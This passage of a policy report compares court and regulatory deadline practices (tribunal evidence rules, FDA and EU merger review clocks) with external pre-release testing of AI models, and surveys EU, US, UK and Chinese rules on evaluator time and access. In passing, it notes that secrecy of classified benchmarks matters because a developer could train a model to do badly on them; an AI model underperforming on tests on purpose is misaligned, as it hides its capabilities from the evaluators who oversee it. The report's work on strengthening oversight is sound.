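Letting the other side reply is the simplest remedy, but the Competition Appeal Tribunal has warned of endless "ping-pong" between experts. American railway regulators have the same problem. In June 2025, Union Pacific asked the Surface Transportation Board to disregard parts of a filing by Metra, Chicago's commuter railway, arguing that Metra had put new evidence into what should have been a rebuttal (Lassen, 2025, *Union Pacific asks STB to disallow some material from latest Metra filing*). In 2026 the Board asked for views on whether to enforce its ban on replies to replies more strictly or relax it. The Board already allows such replies in some proceedings, including disputes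 over freight rates.

Some bodies prevent arguments over native data by requiring it from the start. The Surface Transportation Board requires calculations in Microsoft Office files or another usable native format. The Copyright Royalty Board requires the original electronic file if an exhibit won't convert into a usable PDF, and its examples include a spreadsheet with too many columns to read on a page. These rules add little work, because the party that filed the evidence already has the working file.

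In the Copyright Royalty Board case, such access settled a dispute over replication. Program Suppliers also argued that others could not replicate the main statistical analysis, by a Professor Crawford. The D.C. Circuit rejected the complaint because opposing experts had reproduced his original estimates, and the Board had found no credible evidence of more than a trivial difference.

Program Suppliers later learned that Crawford had run hundreds of preliminary analyses, and asked the court to send the case back. The court refused because the analyses had existed when the parties were exchanging documents, and Program Suppliers could have obtained them with greater diligence. The judges did not have to decide whether an expert should volunteer such material.

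It remains difficult to decide whether experts should disclose every model they tried. Cornerstone Research's *The Road Ahead After the UK CAT Practice Direction* (2026) points out that economists normally refine their models as they go, so it is hard to tell an expert who improves a model from one who keeps changing it until the client likes the answer. A list of all the attempts would help an opponent look for signs of the second, but it would also give them plenty of innocent failures to quote out of context. AI evaluators face the same choice with failed and discarded runs.

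Access to confidential material helped to resolve a dispute over passenger trains on the American Gulf Coast. Amtrak, the national passenger railway, wanted to run trains between New Orleans and Mobile on lines owned by the freight companies CSX and Norfolk Southern. After hearings began in April 2022, the Surface Transportation Board invited more evidence from a computer model of rail traffic and kept the record open until 13 June. On 19 May, Amtrak asked for its own staff to see material from earlier modelling studies, which the freight companies had marked "highly confidential", so that the staff could work with its outside consultants.

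Amtrak asked the Surface Transportation Board to lower the confidentiality of all the material or, failing that, to amend the order protecting it. In *STB Modifies Protective Order in Amtrak Operations in Gulf Coast; Orders Mediation*, the Board amended the order to give certain Amtrak employees access to selected files. Its reasons were that it had requested new modelling itself and that Amtrak would be at a significant disadvantage without the files. It also extended the filing deadline so that Amtrak would have time to use them.

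According to Trains, a railway magazine, CSX and Norfolk Southern replied to Amtrak's new modelling in a 116-page filing. They said Amtrak had picked the scenario with the least delay, and suggested that it had held back such modelling because no honest version would support its case. In July the Surface Transportation Board turned down another Amtrak request to force disclosure.

An adjournment can delay a decision by years. In another dispute over television fees, the copyright judges held a hearing in April 2015 and decided a year later that none of the methods before them was good enough, two of them because they used too little data. The judges set all the evidence aside and ordered a new hearing. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Independent Producers Group v. Copyright Royalty Board* (2020), two of the parties returned with enough data and won. The judges published their final decision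 in April 2019.

Regulators can also return an incomplete application, even a long one. In December 2025, Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern filed a 6,692-page merger application. Two competitors argued that it lacked important documents, and one of them asked for a pause or a new schedule, according to FreightWaves' *BNSF and CN want UP, NS to produce more merger documents*. The Surface Transportation Board returned the application in January, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Take 2* (2026) reports that the companies refiled on 30 April with the missing market-share projections. They said the new version used actual traffic data from all six of the largest North American railways and strengthened their case.

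Tribunals can admit evidence without fully trusting it. In *Microsoft Corporation v Competition and Markets Authority*, the Competition Appeal Tribunal provisionally admitted Microsoft's expert evidence. In *Fenech and Dunne v The FCA*, the Upper Tribunal refused to treat a statement as an expert report because its author had a conflict of interest, but admitted it late as evidence of fact.

The copyright judges normally presume that a claim for fees is valid, but they withdrew this presumption from Independent Producers Group after it filed a claim for a fictitious company and its main witness gave false testimony. The group then had to prove each disputed claim. It also lost its claims for three religious broadcasters because it had failed to hand over a relevant email.

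Exclusion is the most severe remedy, and appeal judges may check who imposed it. Goodyear was defending itself in South Africa against allegations that it had fixed tyre prices between 1999 and 2007. It filed an economist's report on the afternoon of Friday, 10 December 2021, with a preparatory meeting set for the following Tuesday and the main hearing due to start on 1 February. The competition authority objected that it might need its own expert and that Goodyear had never asked for the report to be included in the timetable. The presiding member of the tribunal excluded the report.

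In July 2022, the Competition Appeal Court of South Africa set aside the exclusion of Goodyear's expert report in *Goodyear South Africa (Pty) Ltd v Competition Commission*, because a single member could make only provisional procedural orders and this order was final in effect. The court recognised that Goodyear might suffer irreparable harm if it needed the report for its defence, but took no view on whether it did. Goodyear still had to pay its own legal costs, because the appeal might have been unnecessary if it had acted sooner.

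### What carries over to AI evaluation

A developer that changes a checkpoint after outsiders have tested it leaves them in a similar position to UPS, which never saw the Commission's final econometric model. For example, UK AISI could not verify OpenAI's last changes to the safeguards on GPT-5.5, so its published attack results described an earlier configuration. A late change can create a bigger gap in AI than it did for UPS, because a new checkpoint changes the system being tested, while the Commission revised only its analysis of a merger that stayed the same.

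The "slight chance" standard would be too strict for AI models. Almost any update might have led an evaluator to find something new, so a developer that fixed a flaw in the last week of a review would have to start the review again, and might therefore leave the flaw unfixed. The Copyright Royalty Board's distinction between a correction and a new analysis is more practical, although even a small change to a model can have large effects, and someone has to test the change to find out whether it does.

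The reasoning in *Eisai* applies well to scores. A reader who has only one of METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol is worse off than NICE's consultees, who could at least inspect the formulas. The argument for a working copy is weaker for a helpful-only model or a model's weights, because a leak could help someone attack a computer network, a risk that a spreadsheet about Alzheimer's drugs does not pose. The Gulf Coast order offers a way to handle such material by giving named people access to selected files and extra time. But a regulator backed that order, whereas most AI evaluators have only a contract with the developer.

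The bigger difference between a tribunal and a pre-release evaluation is who controls the evidence and the schedule. A tribunal sets the dates, and a party that misses them risks having its evidence excluded. An AI developer usually controls the model, the internal test results and the launch date. If the developer hands over a checkpoint three days late and still launches on schedule, the evaluator loses three days of work without any loss to the developer. Excluding every late report would make this worse, because a report may be late only because the developer delivered the model late.

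The same imbalance makes it unfair to expect AI evaluators to be as diligent as the D.C. Circuit expected Program Suppliers to be. A party to a lawsuit can ask a judge to enforce its demand for documents, but a developer can refuse an evaluator's request for discarded runs.

*Eisai*, *UPS* and *Portland Cement* also rest on duties that public authorities owe to the people their decisions affect. A private company does not take on those duties merely by publishing a system card. But the practical reason behind the judgments still applies, because nobody can properly check a conclusion without seeing how its author reached it.

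Most evaluations before release have no neutral judge, so the developer and the evaluator settle disputes between themselves, under a contract that may favour the developer. OpenAI, for example, kept a legal right to block METR's conclusions if they depended on non-public information. By contrast, the Competition Appeal Tribunal's practice direction tells lawyers not to influence the content of expert reports, and its president has suggested that the tribunal may go further and order experts to write joint reports without any contact with the legal teams, according to the Expert Witness Institute's *Advocate economists and the Competition Appeal Tribunal*.

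Even without a judge, an evaluator can refuse to endorse what it has not been able to test. Apollo Research, for example, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Developers could support such refusals by adopting the rule in the BGL case that silence is not agreement. If an evaluator has had no time to examine a claim in a system card, the card should describe that claim as unchecked.

Excluding late reports is a poor rule for evaluations of AI models. When a tribunal excludes a late report, the decision mainly hurts the party that filed it. If a developer ignored a late warning that its model helps people make a pathogen, the harm would fall on the public. If only one in five late warnings were correct, ignoring all five would save the developer four unnecessary investigations but let one dangerous flaw through.

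In the BGL ruling, the tribunal let the CMA use Baker's report to put questions that Ralston would have to answer, but did not accept the report as proof. This suggests that a developer could make better use of a late warning by investigating it before release without assuming that it is right. The evaluator would have to supply the transcripts and settings promptly, because the developer would need to study an unfamiliar analysis before responding, just as Ralston did.

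A developer deserves less leniency if it announces just before launch that its own tests have confirmed a fix, because outsiders have had no chance to examine the evidence. The developer can also delay the launch without a tribunal's permission, unlike the CMA in July 2021, which needed permission to move the date.

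## How do other regulators set and extend review deadlines?

In the BGL case, the Competition Appeal Tribunal set dates for a single dispute. Regulators that handle a steady flow of applications instead use a review clock, a standard review period with rules for starting, pausing and extending it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has one for new drugs, and the European Commission has one for mergers. Both clocks start only when the regulator has a usable file. They differ most when time runs out before the review is finished, since the drug stays off the market but the merger can go ahead.

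### The drug clock

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA), drug companies pay fees towards the cost of reviews, and the FDA commits to target dates. Congress has renewed the act six times, and the current version expires on 30 September 2027, according to *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026), a paper from BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association. The FDA discusses the targets with the industry and other groups before each renewal. The current targets are in the FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, known as the goals letter.

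The table applies them to an invented application for a new molecular entity, a drug whose active ingredient the FDA has not approved before.

| Step | Timing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting to agree what the application must contain | Usually at least two months before submission | By 2 January 2026 |
| FDA receives the application | Day 0 | 2 March 2026 |
| Last date for any parts that the FDA agreed to accept late | Day 30 | 1 April 2026 |
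| Completeness check ends and the review clock starts | Day 60 | 1 May 2026 |
| FDA writes to the company about problems so far and the timetable | By day 74 | 15 May 2026 |
| Priority goal | Six months after day 60 | 1 November 2026 |
| Standard goal | Ten months after day 60 | 1 March 2027 |
| Standard goal with an extension | Three months later | 1 June 2027 |

After a company applies for approval of a drug, the FDA spends the first 60 days deciding whether the application is complete enough to review. Including those 60 days, the FDA's goal is to finish a standard review within 12 months of receiving the application. The goal is eight months for a priority review, which is for drugs that promise a significant improvement in treating a serious condition. The FDA has committed to meeting these goals for 90% of applications.

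At the meeting before submission, the company and the FDA can agree that a few parts of the application will arrive up to 30 days after the rest. For example, the company might send 15-month data on how well the drug keeps, to update the 12-month data in the application. It can't send the full report of a major clinical trial late.

If the file is incomplete, nearly all the burden falls on the company. The FDA can refuse to accept the file for review, and the company then has to fix it and apply again. Federal regulations, in eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, let the company insist on a review "over protest", but this is rarely attractive. Under the FDA goals letter, reviewers will generally not read anything the company adds later or ask it for more information, and if they turn the drug down, the usual targets do not apply to a second attempt.

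Once the review has begun, the FDA does not pause the clock for missing information. It can, however, extend the goal date by three months if the company submits a major amendment, such as a report of a new safety study or a substantial reanalysis of an old one. The FDA can grant only one extension in each review cycle, and should normally do so only if the new material could lead to approval in that cycle. It can also add three months if it finds that the company left a factory off the list of sites to inspect.

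Suppose the company in the example submits a new safety study on 15 February 2027. The FDA would have two weeks to examine it without an extension and about 15 weeks with one. According to eCFR's *Amendments to an unapproved NDA, supplement, or resubmission*, a company that submits a major amendment in the last three months of a cycle thereby agrees to the extension. The FDA may instead leave the study for the next cycle. The regulation provides no extension for a major amendment that arrives earlier, although the goals letter allows one at any point in the cycle.

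The FDA tells the company about significant problems in a call around the midpoint of the review and again at a meeting near the end. It then either approves the drug or sends a "complete response letter", which ends the review cycle because the drug is not ready for approval. The company can correct the problems and resubmit, and the FDA aims to decide within two or six months, depending on the class of resubmission.

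If the FDA misses the goal date, the company has to keep waiting, because it may not sell the drug before approval. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, a 2008 news summary, pointed out that no law requires the FDA to meet the deadline. The regulations set a shorter review cycle of 180 days, but the FDA and the company can agree to change it. The FDA publishes its results against the targets, which gives it a reason to meet them even without a legal penalty.

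### The merger clock

Companies planning a large merger in the European Union must notify the Commission, and they normally can't complete the deal until the review ends. The Commission first decides whether the merger raises serious doubts about competition. If so, it opens a full second-phase investigation.

| Stage | Usual limit | Longer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 25 working days | 35, if the companies offer remedies or a member state asks to take over the case |
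| Phase 2 | 90 working days | 105, if the companies offer remedies 55 or more working days into the phase |
| Extra time in phase 2 | None | Up to 20 working days, if the companies request it or agree to it |

The two phases together take up to 115 working days under the usual limits and 160 with every extension. Before notifying a deal, companies can also discuss it with the Commission in confidence, and that time does not count toward these limits.

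Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/914* (2023), the review period starts on the working day after the Commission receives a complete notification. If a notification has an important gap, it takes effect only when the Commission receives the missing information, and misleading information counts as missing. If the facts change after notification in a way that could significantly affect the assessment, the Commission may treat the notification as taking effect on the day it receives the new facts, which restarts the review period.

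The EU's General Court took a similar approach in July 2025 to the deadline for national authorities to ask the Commission to take over certain mergers. Authorities have 15 working days. According to *Referrals under Article 22 EUMR*, a note by the law firm Baker Botts, that period starts only when someone sends the authority relevant and sufficient information, so merely telling it about the deal is not enough.

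Unlike the FDA, the Commission can stop its clock partway through a review. It usually first sends the company a simple request for information with a deadline. If the company misses the deadline or sends only part of the material, the Commission can adopt a formal decision ordering it to supply what is missing. The suspension then runs from the original deadline until the Commission has the complete and correct information or says it no longer needs it.

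Suppose a company's deadline to answer a request passes at the end of working day 40 of phase 2. The Commission issues its formal decision three working days later, and the company takes another 12 to answer in full. None of those 15 working days counts toward phase 2, so the Commission still has the 50 working days it would have had if the company had answered on time.

The European Commission suspended its review of a joint venture between the paper companies UPM and Sappi. EUWID's *EU Temporarily Suspends Review of UPM-Sappi Joint Venture* (2026) reports that the Commission ordered the suspension on 29 May 2026 and backdated it to 26 May. The suspension pushed back the 8 September deadline, and the Commission would set a new one once it had the missing documents. UPM called the suspension a standard procedure.

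The Commission can also suspend the deadline if a company refuses an inspection, fails to report an important change, or causes someone else to answer late. It cannot suspend the deadline just because its own staff are behind. The companies bear the consequences of the delay, and the Commission can also fine them up to 1% of turnover for incorrect or misleading information and impose daily penalties until they comply with a formal order.

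If the Commission reaches the deadline without a decision, the merger counts as approved. Companies could exploit this by answering the Commission's requests slowly, and suspending the deadline removes that advantage. Music Business Worldwide's *EU pauses probe into Universal’s $775m Downtown deal* gives this as one purpose of the rule, and adds that a pause gives companies more time to compile complicated material. The FDA has less need for such a rule because a drug company that answers slowly mainly delays its own product.

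Approval by default protects companies from a regulator that never decides, but it puts heavy pressure on the Commission's staff. They must still give companies time to comment on the evidence, as *Commission v UPS* confirmed.

### Do deadlines make reviews worse?

Drug reviews became faster after PDUFA, with the average falling from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by KFF Health News. Critics worried that the FDA was rushing some approvals to meet its targets.

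In *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that FDA approvals bunched up in the weeks before review deadlines after the act took effect. They then used a statistical model to test whether drugs approved in the two months before their deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at any other time.

| Later event | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
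|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stops selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups. If companies withdrew 2% of the drugs approved at other times, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean they withdrew about 10% of those approved just before a deadline. The confidence interval would range from under 3% to 36%. Safety withdrawals are rare, so moving a few drugs from one group to the other could change the result a lot.

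Three FDA staff members, Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, disputed the accuracy of the study's data in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the study. Carpenter and colleagues published a corrected analysis alongside the letter and maintained that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems. The odds ratios in the table come from the original paper, so they may misstate the true size of the effect.

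A later study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay, Moffitt and Nall, 2012), found a similar pattern, linking approvals just before a deadline to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. It also examined the FDA's advisory committees and suggested that deadlines may harm discussion late in a review. The study shares an author with the first, so it is not a fully independent check.

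*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) examined 222 drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Those approved near their deadline had safety events at 1.9 times the rate of the others (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). A later review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, fairly describes the work by Carpenter and colleagues as suggesting a "potential link" between deadlines and the quality of decisions.

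None of these studies shows that a longer review would have made the drugs safer. A drug that the FDA approves the week before its deadline has had a longer review than one it approves four months earlier. Downing and colleagues found fewer safety events among products with reviews shorter than 200 days, though many of those were presumably easy cases.

Differences in how hard drugs are to review could produce the whole effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose the FDA approves 80 straightforward drugs well before their deadlines and 20 difficult ones in the last two months. Companies later withdraw 2% of the straightforward drugs and 10% of the difficult ones because of risks that no review could have found. The odds ratio is about 5.4, close to the one in the 2008 study, even though the deadline caused no harm. Three more months of review would delay the difficult approvals without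 preventing any withdrawals.

Approvals bunch just before deadlines, which shows that deadlines affect when the FDA decides. Tired reviewers with a target to meet could plausibly also accept weak answers. To separate the effect of deadlines from the difficulty of the cases, researchers would need to compare similar drugs that had different deadlines for unrelated reasons, such as a change in the rules. They would also have to count the patients who went without a useful drug while the FDA took longer.

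### How AI evaluations differ

AI developers usually release a model after an outside evaluation ends, just as a merger goes ahead when the regulator runs out of time to review it. But unlike merger regulators, most evaluators cannot block a release or pause the deadline. If OpenAI was responsible for the day that SecureBio lost in its evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, a rule like the Commission's would have extended the review by a day.

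The FDA and the Commission can make a company wait longer when it causes a delay, because the company needs their permission. An AI evaluator can put the same rules in a contract, but they will protect its testing time only if the developer also agrees to postpone the launch.

AI models also change more during a review than drugs do. A drug company can't use a major amendment to seek approval for a use that was not in its application, and under some types of application it can't switch to a different active ingredient. But METR received a new checkpoint partway through its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Following the Commission's rule on changed facts would probably mean starting the review again, but a developer that updated its model every three weeks would never finish a 25-working-day review if each new checkpoint restarted the clock.

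A 12-month review of an AI model would also be out of date by the time it finished. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra between April and November 2026. But the 30-day access period for AI models in the United States is only half as long as the FDA's completeness check. Neither comparison shows how long an AI evaluation should take, because drug reviewers mostly examine evidence that a company has spent years collecting, while AI evaluators often have to run the tests themselves.

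The studies of drug deadlines also concern officials who must approve or reject a product. An FDA reviewer who still has doubts on the last day can keep the drug off the market by sending a complete response letter, but most AI evaluators cannot block a model's release.

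## What do current AI rules and agreements require?

The main rules in the European Union, the United States and Britain do not let independent evaluators delay a launch. The EU comes closest to guaranteeing them time. Companies that sign its code of practice promise evaluators an adequate period, and the code gives 20 business days as an example. The US government wants to examine the most capable models for up to 30 days, but developers can decline. China requires a security assessment before some AI services launch, though companies can do it themselves.

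### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that are capable enough to pose "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks. The Act does not set a testing period. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives the details.

Companies can choose whether to sign the code. Regulators presume that a company following the code complies with the Act, and CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, describes this as a strong incentive to sign. Meta declined in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements.

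Appendix 3.4 requires signatories to give evaluation teams enough time to prepare their tests, fix faults, run the tests and analyse the results. The time needed depends on the risk, the evaluation method and how new the method is. The appendix gives only one figure, "at least 20 business days", as an example of an appropriate period for "most systemic risks and model evaluation methods".

Signatories must therefore give evaluators adequate time, with 20 business days as a guide to what counts as adequate. A signatory that gave an evaluator eight days would not automatically break the code, but it would need a good reason to think eight days were enough. An evaluator using an untried method could argue for more than 20 days.

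Appendix 3.5 of the guide also requires signatories to give independent external evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources, and refers to Appendix 3.4 for what counts as adequate. These evaluations are part of the full risk assessment that a signatory must complete before putting the model on the EU market, so the 20 days should fall before release.

Appendix 3.4 also calls for fairly broad access. Teams should get, as appropriate, the model's written reasoning, its internal values and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. They should also get the system prompt, relevant training data, past test results and enough computing power to repeat their runs. The phrase "as appropriate" leaves developers a lot of discretion, and Charnock and colleagues have tried to make it more definite by proposing three access levels.

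A company does not need an outside evaluator for a particular risk if its model is about as safe as, or safer than, an older model that has already been through the process. The new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The company must also have no reason to expect the new model to cause harm in materially different ways. A cheaper, weaker version of an existing model could easily qualify, but a model that set new records in hacking could not use this exemption for cyber risk.

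The code also exempts a company that searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint one. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. The final text is close to an earlier proposal by interface, a European think tank, for outside assessment by default, with an exemption only after a four-week search.

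This exemption could matter a great deal while there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations, because a developer could search in good faith and find none available. A search of 20 business days followed by an evaluation of the same length takes eight weeks, so a company that starts looking a month before launch has no time left for the evaluation.

### When a European review is unfinished

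The code does not specify what happens if an outside evaluation is still running on the planned launch date. Outside evaluations are part of the full risk assessment, so launching in the middle of one would be hard to reconcile with the code. But the developer makes the final judgement, and no evaluator has to agree. According to the text hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a signatory may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for problems such as tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability.

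The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, learns about the evaluation from the developer's Model Report. The report must describe the access and resources that outside evaluators received and include any available reports from them. If there was no outside evaluator, the report must justify that. It must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples would reveal a test that was broken throughout, but probably not a fault that affected one run in a hundred.

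The developer normally has to deliver the Model Report by the time it launches the model. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, as long as the developer sends an interim version without delay. The interim version has to explain the decision to proceed, including whether and how outside evaluators influenced it. It does not have to include the evaluators' reports or describe the access they had. The AI Office might therefore not learn until about three weeks after launch that an evaluator had only three days with the model.

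After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released versions of each model and to matching versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. Signatories normally can't delay publication of these evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. If a signatory deliberately changes a released model enough to undermine its earlier safety case, it must complete a new full assessment before making the change available.

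### The Commission's own power to evaluate models

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this to check whether a company complies with the Act, if the company's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. Each request for access must give its reasons, set a deadline for the company to provide access and state the possible fines, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. The deadline does not set how long the experts will then have with the model.

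A regulation on how the Commission will use the power took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, covers how evaluations are conducted and how experts are selected. The law firm CMS wrote that, under the draft version, the Commission might require access through APIs, source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure. Private evaluators of closed models have had nothing comparable. In its comments on the draft, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argued that restricted access significantly affects how rigorous evaluations are and how far their findings can be trusted.

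The Commission does not have to evaluate a model before its release, and the company does not need to wait for an evaluation to release it. But if an evaluation reveals a serious problem, the AI Act lets the Commission require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. None of the American or British arrangements gives the evaluating body a comparable power.

### The American executive order

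On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable AI models before release.

A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, based on a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer can also help choose those partners, who get early access partly so they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, such as banks and hospitals.

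The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government could have access from 1 September, two months before the public launch. tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report based on Axios, instead places the 30 days before the model's public debut. The order does not explain how to count the 30 days for a model that goes straight to the public.

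The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence or advance approval. The developer can release the model even if the government is still testing when the 30 days end, and can choose to offer only five days of access, or none. The order requires protection for confidential information and intellectual property, but does not specify which version of the model the government should receive or whether it can inspect the model's internals.

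Lawyers doubt that participation will feel voluntary. A legal analysis on Mondaq suggested that companies might find it hard to refuse because doing so could damage their reputation and draw attention from national-security officials. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) pointed to the classified benchmarks and government-managed review period as a substantial apparatus for a formally voluntary scheme. Such pressure may persuade a company to take part, but it does not set how much time the company should give.

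### A finished framework that outsiders can't read

An official confirmed to CBS News that the agencies had completed the framework by its 1 August deadline, but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). An official quoted by tportal said the government would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified.

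The White House still had not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then, a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups was calling for its publication. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules, because open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

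Even the large companies may have had little time with the final text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to tportal. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported, citing people familiar with the plans, that those three companies and Meta had not seen the framework's details as of 4 August, the day of the White House briefing. Both reports can be true if the companies saw the draft but not the final version. Semafor also reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way.

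Secrecy makes sense for the classified test questions, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them. It is harder to justify for the length of the review, the model version or the dispute rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objected that the NSA director both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models cross it, and that no outside expert can catch a mistake.

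### Other American agreements

US CAISI's agreements with developers predate the executive order. In August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The announcement set no minimum testing period. CAISI had one week each to test Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which suggests that the agreements leave the length to be decided for each model. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has only a consulting role under the executive order. The order's May draft gave the secretary of commerce no consulting role, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

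On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- third-party auditors who check the controls independently
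- a board committee that reviews the audits and makes sure the company fixes problems

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) also mentions third-party evaluations among the commitments. But none of the four layers sets a testing period or requires developers to wait for an auditor before launch. The accord also has no formal enforcement, although Trump called it "morally binding".

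CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim for a board committee to meet by the end of January to review compliance. An auditor would normally check the standards, but they are due in the same month as the first board review, so the board may have little outside evidence to consider.

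### State laws

California and New York have both passed laws on frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury noted in June 2026. Both laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks and how much third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluator can comply by saying so.

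New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not require an outsider to test each model before launch.

Illinois instead requires annual audits. An audit can establish whether a company follows its own safety procedures, but it isn't timed to model releases. If an auditor finishes in January and the company releases a new model in February, the next audit may be 11 months away. A company could pass every audit and still give evaluators only three days with each model, unless its own procedures promise more.

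The state laws may not last in their present form. Pillsbury also described a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would create federal rules and temporarily override some state AI laws.

### Britain, China and the evaluators' own standard

Britain has no law that requires developers to give UK AISI access to a model before release. The institute depends on voluntary agreements, and there is no public minimum for time or access. Anthropic could therefore release Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving the institute access. The voluntary approach has still produced some of the most detailed outside testing on record, but each developer decides whether to keep taking part.

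China's binding Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms if their public services could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, companies complete both steps before they open such a service to the public. They can do the assessment themselves or hire a third party, so the requirement does not guarantee an independent test.

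The Chinese assessment also has a different purpose from most evaluations by METR or SecureBio. A technical document published by a national standards committee in February 2024 requires testing a model on a random sample of at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The categories are largely illegal or politically sensitive content, discrimination and violations of other people's rights. A 10% failure rate may be tolerable for offensive answers, but it would be far too high for instructions on making a pathogen.

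AEF-1, a standard that evaluators wrote through the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. Its usual minimum of 20 business days matches the example in the European code. Evaluators can use the standard to ask for better terms and to show readers how far an evaluation fell short, but it does not oblige developers to accept those terms.

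### The instruments side by side

| Instrument | Who reviews | When | How long | Access | Binding? | If the review is unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The developer and independent evaluators, with exemptions | Before the model enters the EU market | Adequate time, with at least 20 business days as an example | As appropriate, including internals and the version with the fewest safeguards | Voluntary to sign, but tied to a binding law | Not spelled out; the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable |
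| AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission or experts it appoints | When the Commission decides | No fixed period | APIs, source code and other technical means | Yes, with fines | No automatic effect on release |
| US executive order | Federal agencies | Before release to trusted partners | Up to 30 calendar days | No public details | No | The developer can release |
| US CAISI agreements | US CAISI | Before and after release | No public minimum | Agreed with the developer | Voluntary to join | The developer can release |
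| White House accord | External auditors and a board committee | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | No set period | Not specified | No | No stated consequence |
| California and New York laws | No outside reviewer required | Disclosure when a model launches and when serious incidents occur | No set period | None required for evaluators | Yes | Release does not depend on an outside review |
| Illinois law | Auditor | Every year | Not tied to a model's launch | Evidence about the company's practices | Yes | An audit is not a test before release |
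| UK arrangements | UK AISI | Before release, if the developer agrees | No public minimum | Agreed with the developer | No | The developer can release |
| China's Interim Measures | The company or a third party it hires; the authorities handle registration | Before a covered service opens to the public | No set testing period | The company tests its own service | Yes | The service should not open |
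| AEF-1 | Independent evaluators | During an evaluation | Often at least 20 business days | Minimum conditions for evaluators | No | The developer can release |

### A floor of 20 days and a ceiling of 30

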